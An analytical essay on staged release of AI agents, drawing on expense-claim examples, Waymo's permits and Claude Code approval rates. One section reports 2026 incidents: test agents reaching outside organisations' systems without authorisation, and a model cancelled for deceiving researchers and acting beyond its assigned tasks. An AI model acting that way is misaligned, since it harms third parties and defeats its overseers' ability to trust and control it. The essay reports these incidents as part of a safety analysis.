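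People may pay closer attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a harmless plan just to change it, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully. A clerk might catch more mistakes by reviewing one summary of a claim than by approving each of an agent's 50 clicks.

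### Handing over the doubtful cases

An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can take on work more gradually. Suppose the accounts department will let the agent work alone only if no more than 1% of the claims it handles go wrong. The claims come in three kinds.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear receipts | 60% | 1% |
| Missing details | 30% | 5% |
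| Foreign currency | 10% | 40% |

The agent fails on 6.1% of all claims. If it can't tell which claims are risky, the department doesn't give it any. If it recognises the risky ones and hands them to a clerk, it can handle the 60% of claims that have clear receipts straight away.

If all three failure rates halve every year, the agent can also handle claims with missing details after about 15 months, and all claims after two years and seven months. The agent that can't recognise risky claims handles no claims until then, when it starts handling all of them. Both agents improve at the same rate, but use of the first grows in three smaller steps. With many kinds of claim, its use would grow nearly smoothly.

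Agents still have difficulty telling their likely failures from their successes, as Rabanser and colleagues found on general-assistant tasks. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by ai-agent-economy, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupt it. This doesn't show that it asks at the right times.

Handing over doubtful cases also requires someone to be available to take over, so it works less well when many runs become doubtful for the same reason. Waymo designs its cars to reach a safe state, for instance by stopping, when conditions go beyond their limits. If one car in a thousand stops, a remote team can help it quickly, but during the San Francisco power cut many cars needed help at once. Waymo (2026) told the commission that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

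### The steps that gates create

Formal stages can turn steady improvement into a series of jumps. Suppose a department handles 500 claims a month and gives its agent more freedom when it has shown 99% reliability, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Showing 99% takes about 300 claims without a failure, or less than three weeks. Showing 99.9% takes six months, and 99.99% takes five years. The agent's permissions change only three times, even if its reliability improves smoothly.

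Review can add further delay. Nearly nine months passed between the DMV's approval of Waymo's latest expansion and the California Public Utilities Commission's approval. The commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* notes that a company keeps its existing permissions while staff consider a request for more, so the review does not stop existing service.

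California held back driverless trucks for much longer, and did not allow companies to test heavy ones on its roads until the April 2026 rules, in development since around 2014. Trucks must now complete 500,000 miles of testing at each phase. Many Californian companies had meanwhile tested their trucks in other states such as Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Strict rules in one state can therefore move early use elsewhere, so the state that imposed them gains less experience.

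Withdrawals can be even more abrupt, as when Cruise lost its permits. The new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in certain weather when public safety requires it, so it can respond to a fault in one setting without closing the whole service. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's cars covered only freeways, so it reduced service less than a full suspension would have.

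### The pauses and shelved release of 2026

Staged release protects the public only if the early stages are safe. In 2026, agents in testing at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of outside organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents reached those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

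Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations that month and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access blocked.

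OpenAI used the pause to test and strengthen its protections. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.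 A developer who judged the model only by its capabilities might have released it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users of OpenAI's most advanced model had waited about 11 weeks since GPT-6 Astra without an intermediate version. If each new version improved on the last by about the same amount, they got one step twice the usual size instead of two ordinary ones. No published measurement shows how large the step was.

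The training pauses were too short to affect the long-run trend much. If time horizons double every four months, a complete halt of 11 days leaves them about 6% shorter than they would have been, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any current measurement. Cancelling one release had a larger effect on the progress that users saw.

### Weighing gradual release

The main argument for gradual release is that developers can find failures while few people are using the agent. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars, for example, require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes. The state wrote those requirements after emergency workers had spent years dealing with driverless cars. Individual users adapt too. Claude Code users approve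 more sessions automatically as they gain experience.

The main drawback of staged release is that people wait longer for the benefits. Waymo estimates that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, a delay that prevented Waymo from replacing five million miles of human driving would have led to about 15 extra injury crashes. The latest permit delay probably led to fewer, because Waymo was still validating its cars in Sacramento when the permit arrived and could not have used the whole area earlier. Its cars also drive many miles without a passenger, and those miles replace no human driving.

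Whether a staged release is worth the delay depends on how likely the agent is to cause severe or widespread harm. Developers can quickly release an assistant that drafts reports for an expert to edit to many users, because most of its mistakes are easy to reverse. A new version of a payment agent could make the same mistake in thousands of accounts in a day, so even a short trial with a small group can prevent far more harm than the delay causes.

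Trials are less useful when they leave out the riskiest work. The Claude for Chrome pilot blocked financial websites, which protected users but gave no evidence of how the agent would handle them. An expense agent needs those sites to match receipts to card charges. If Anthropic unblocked these sites, the agent's record elsewhere would not justify giving everyone access at once. The company would need to start again with a small group and reversible tasks, as Waymo does when it validates its cars in each new area before removing the driver.
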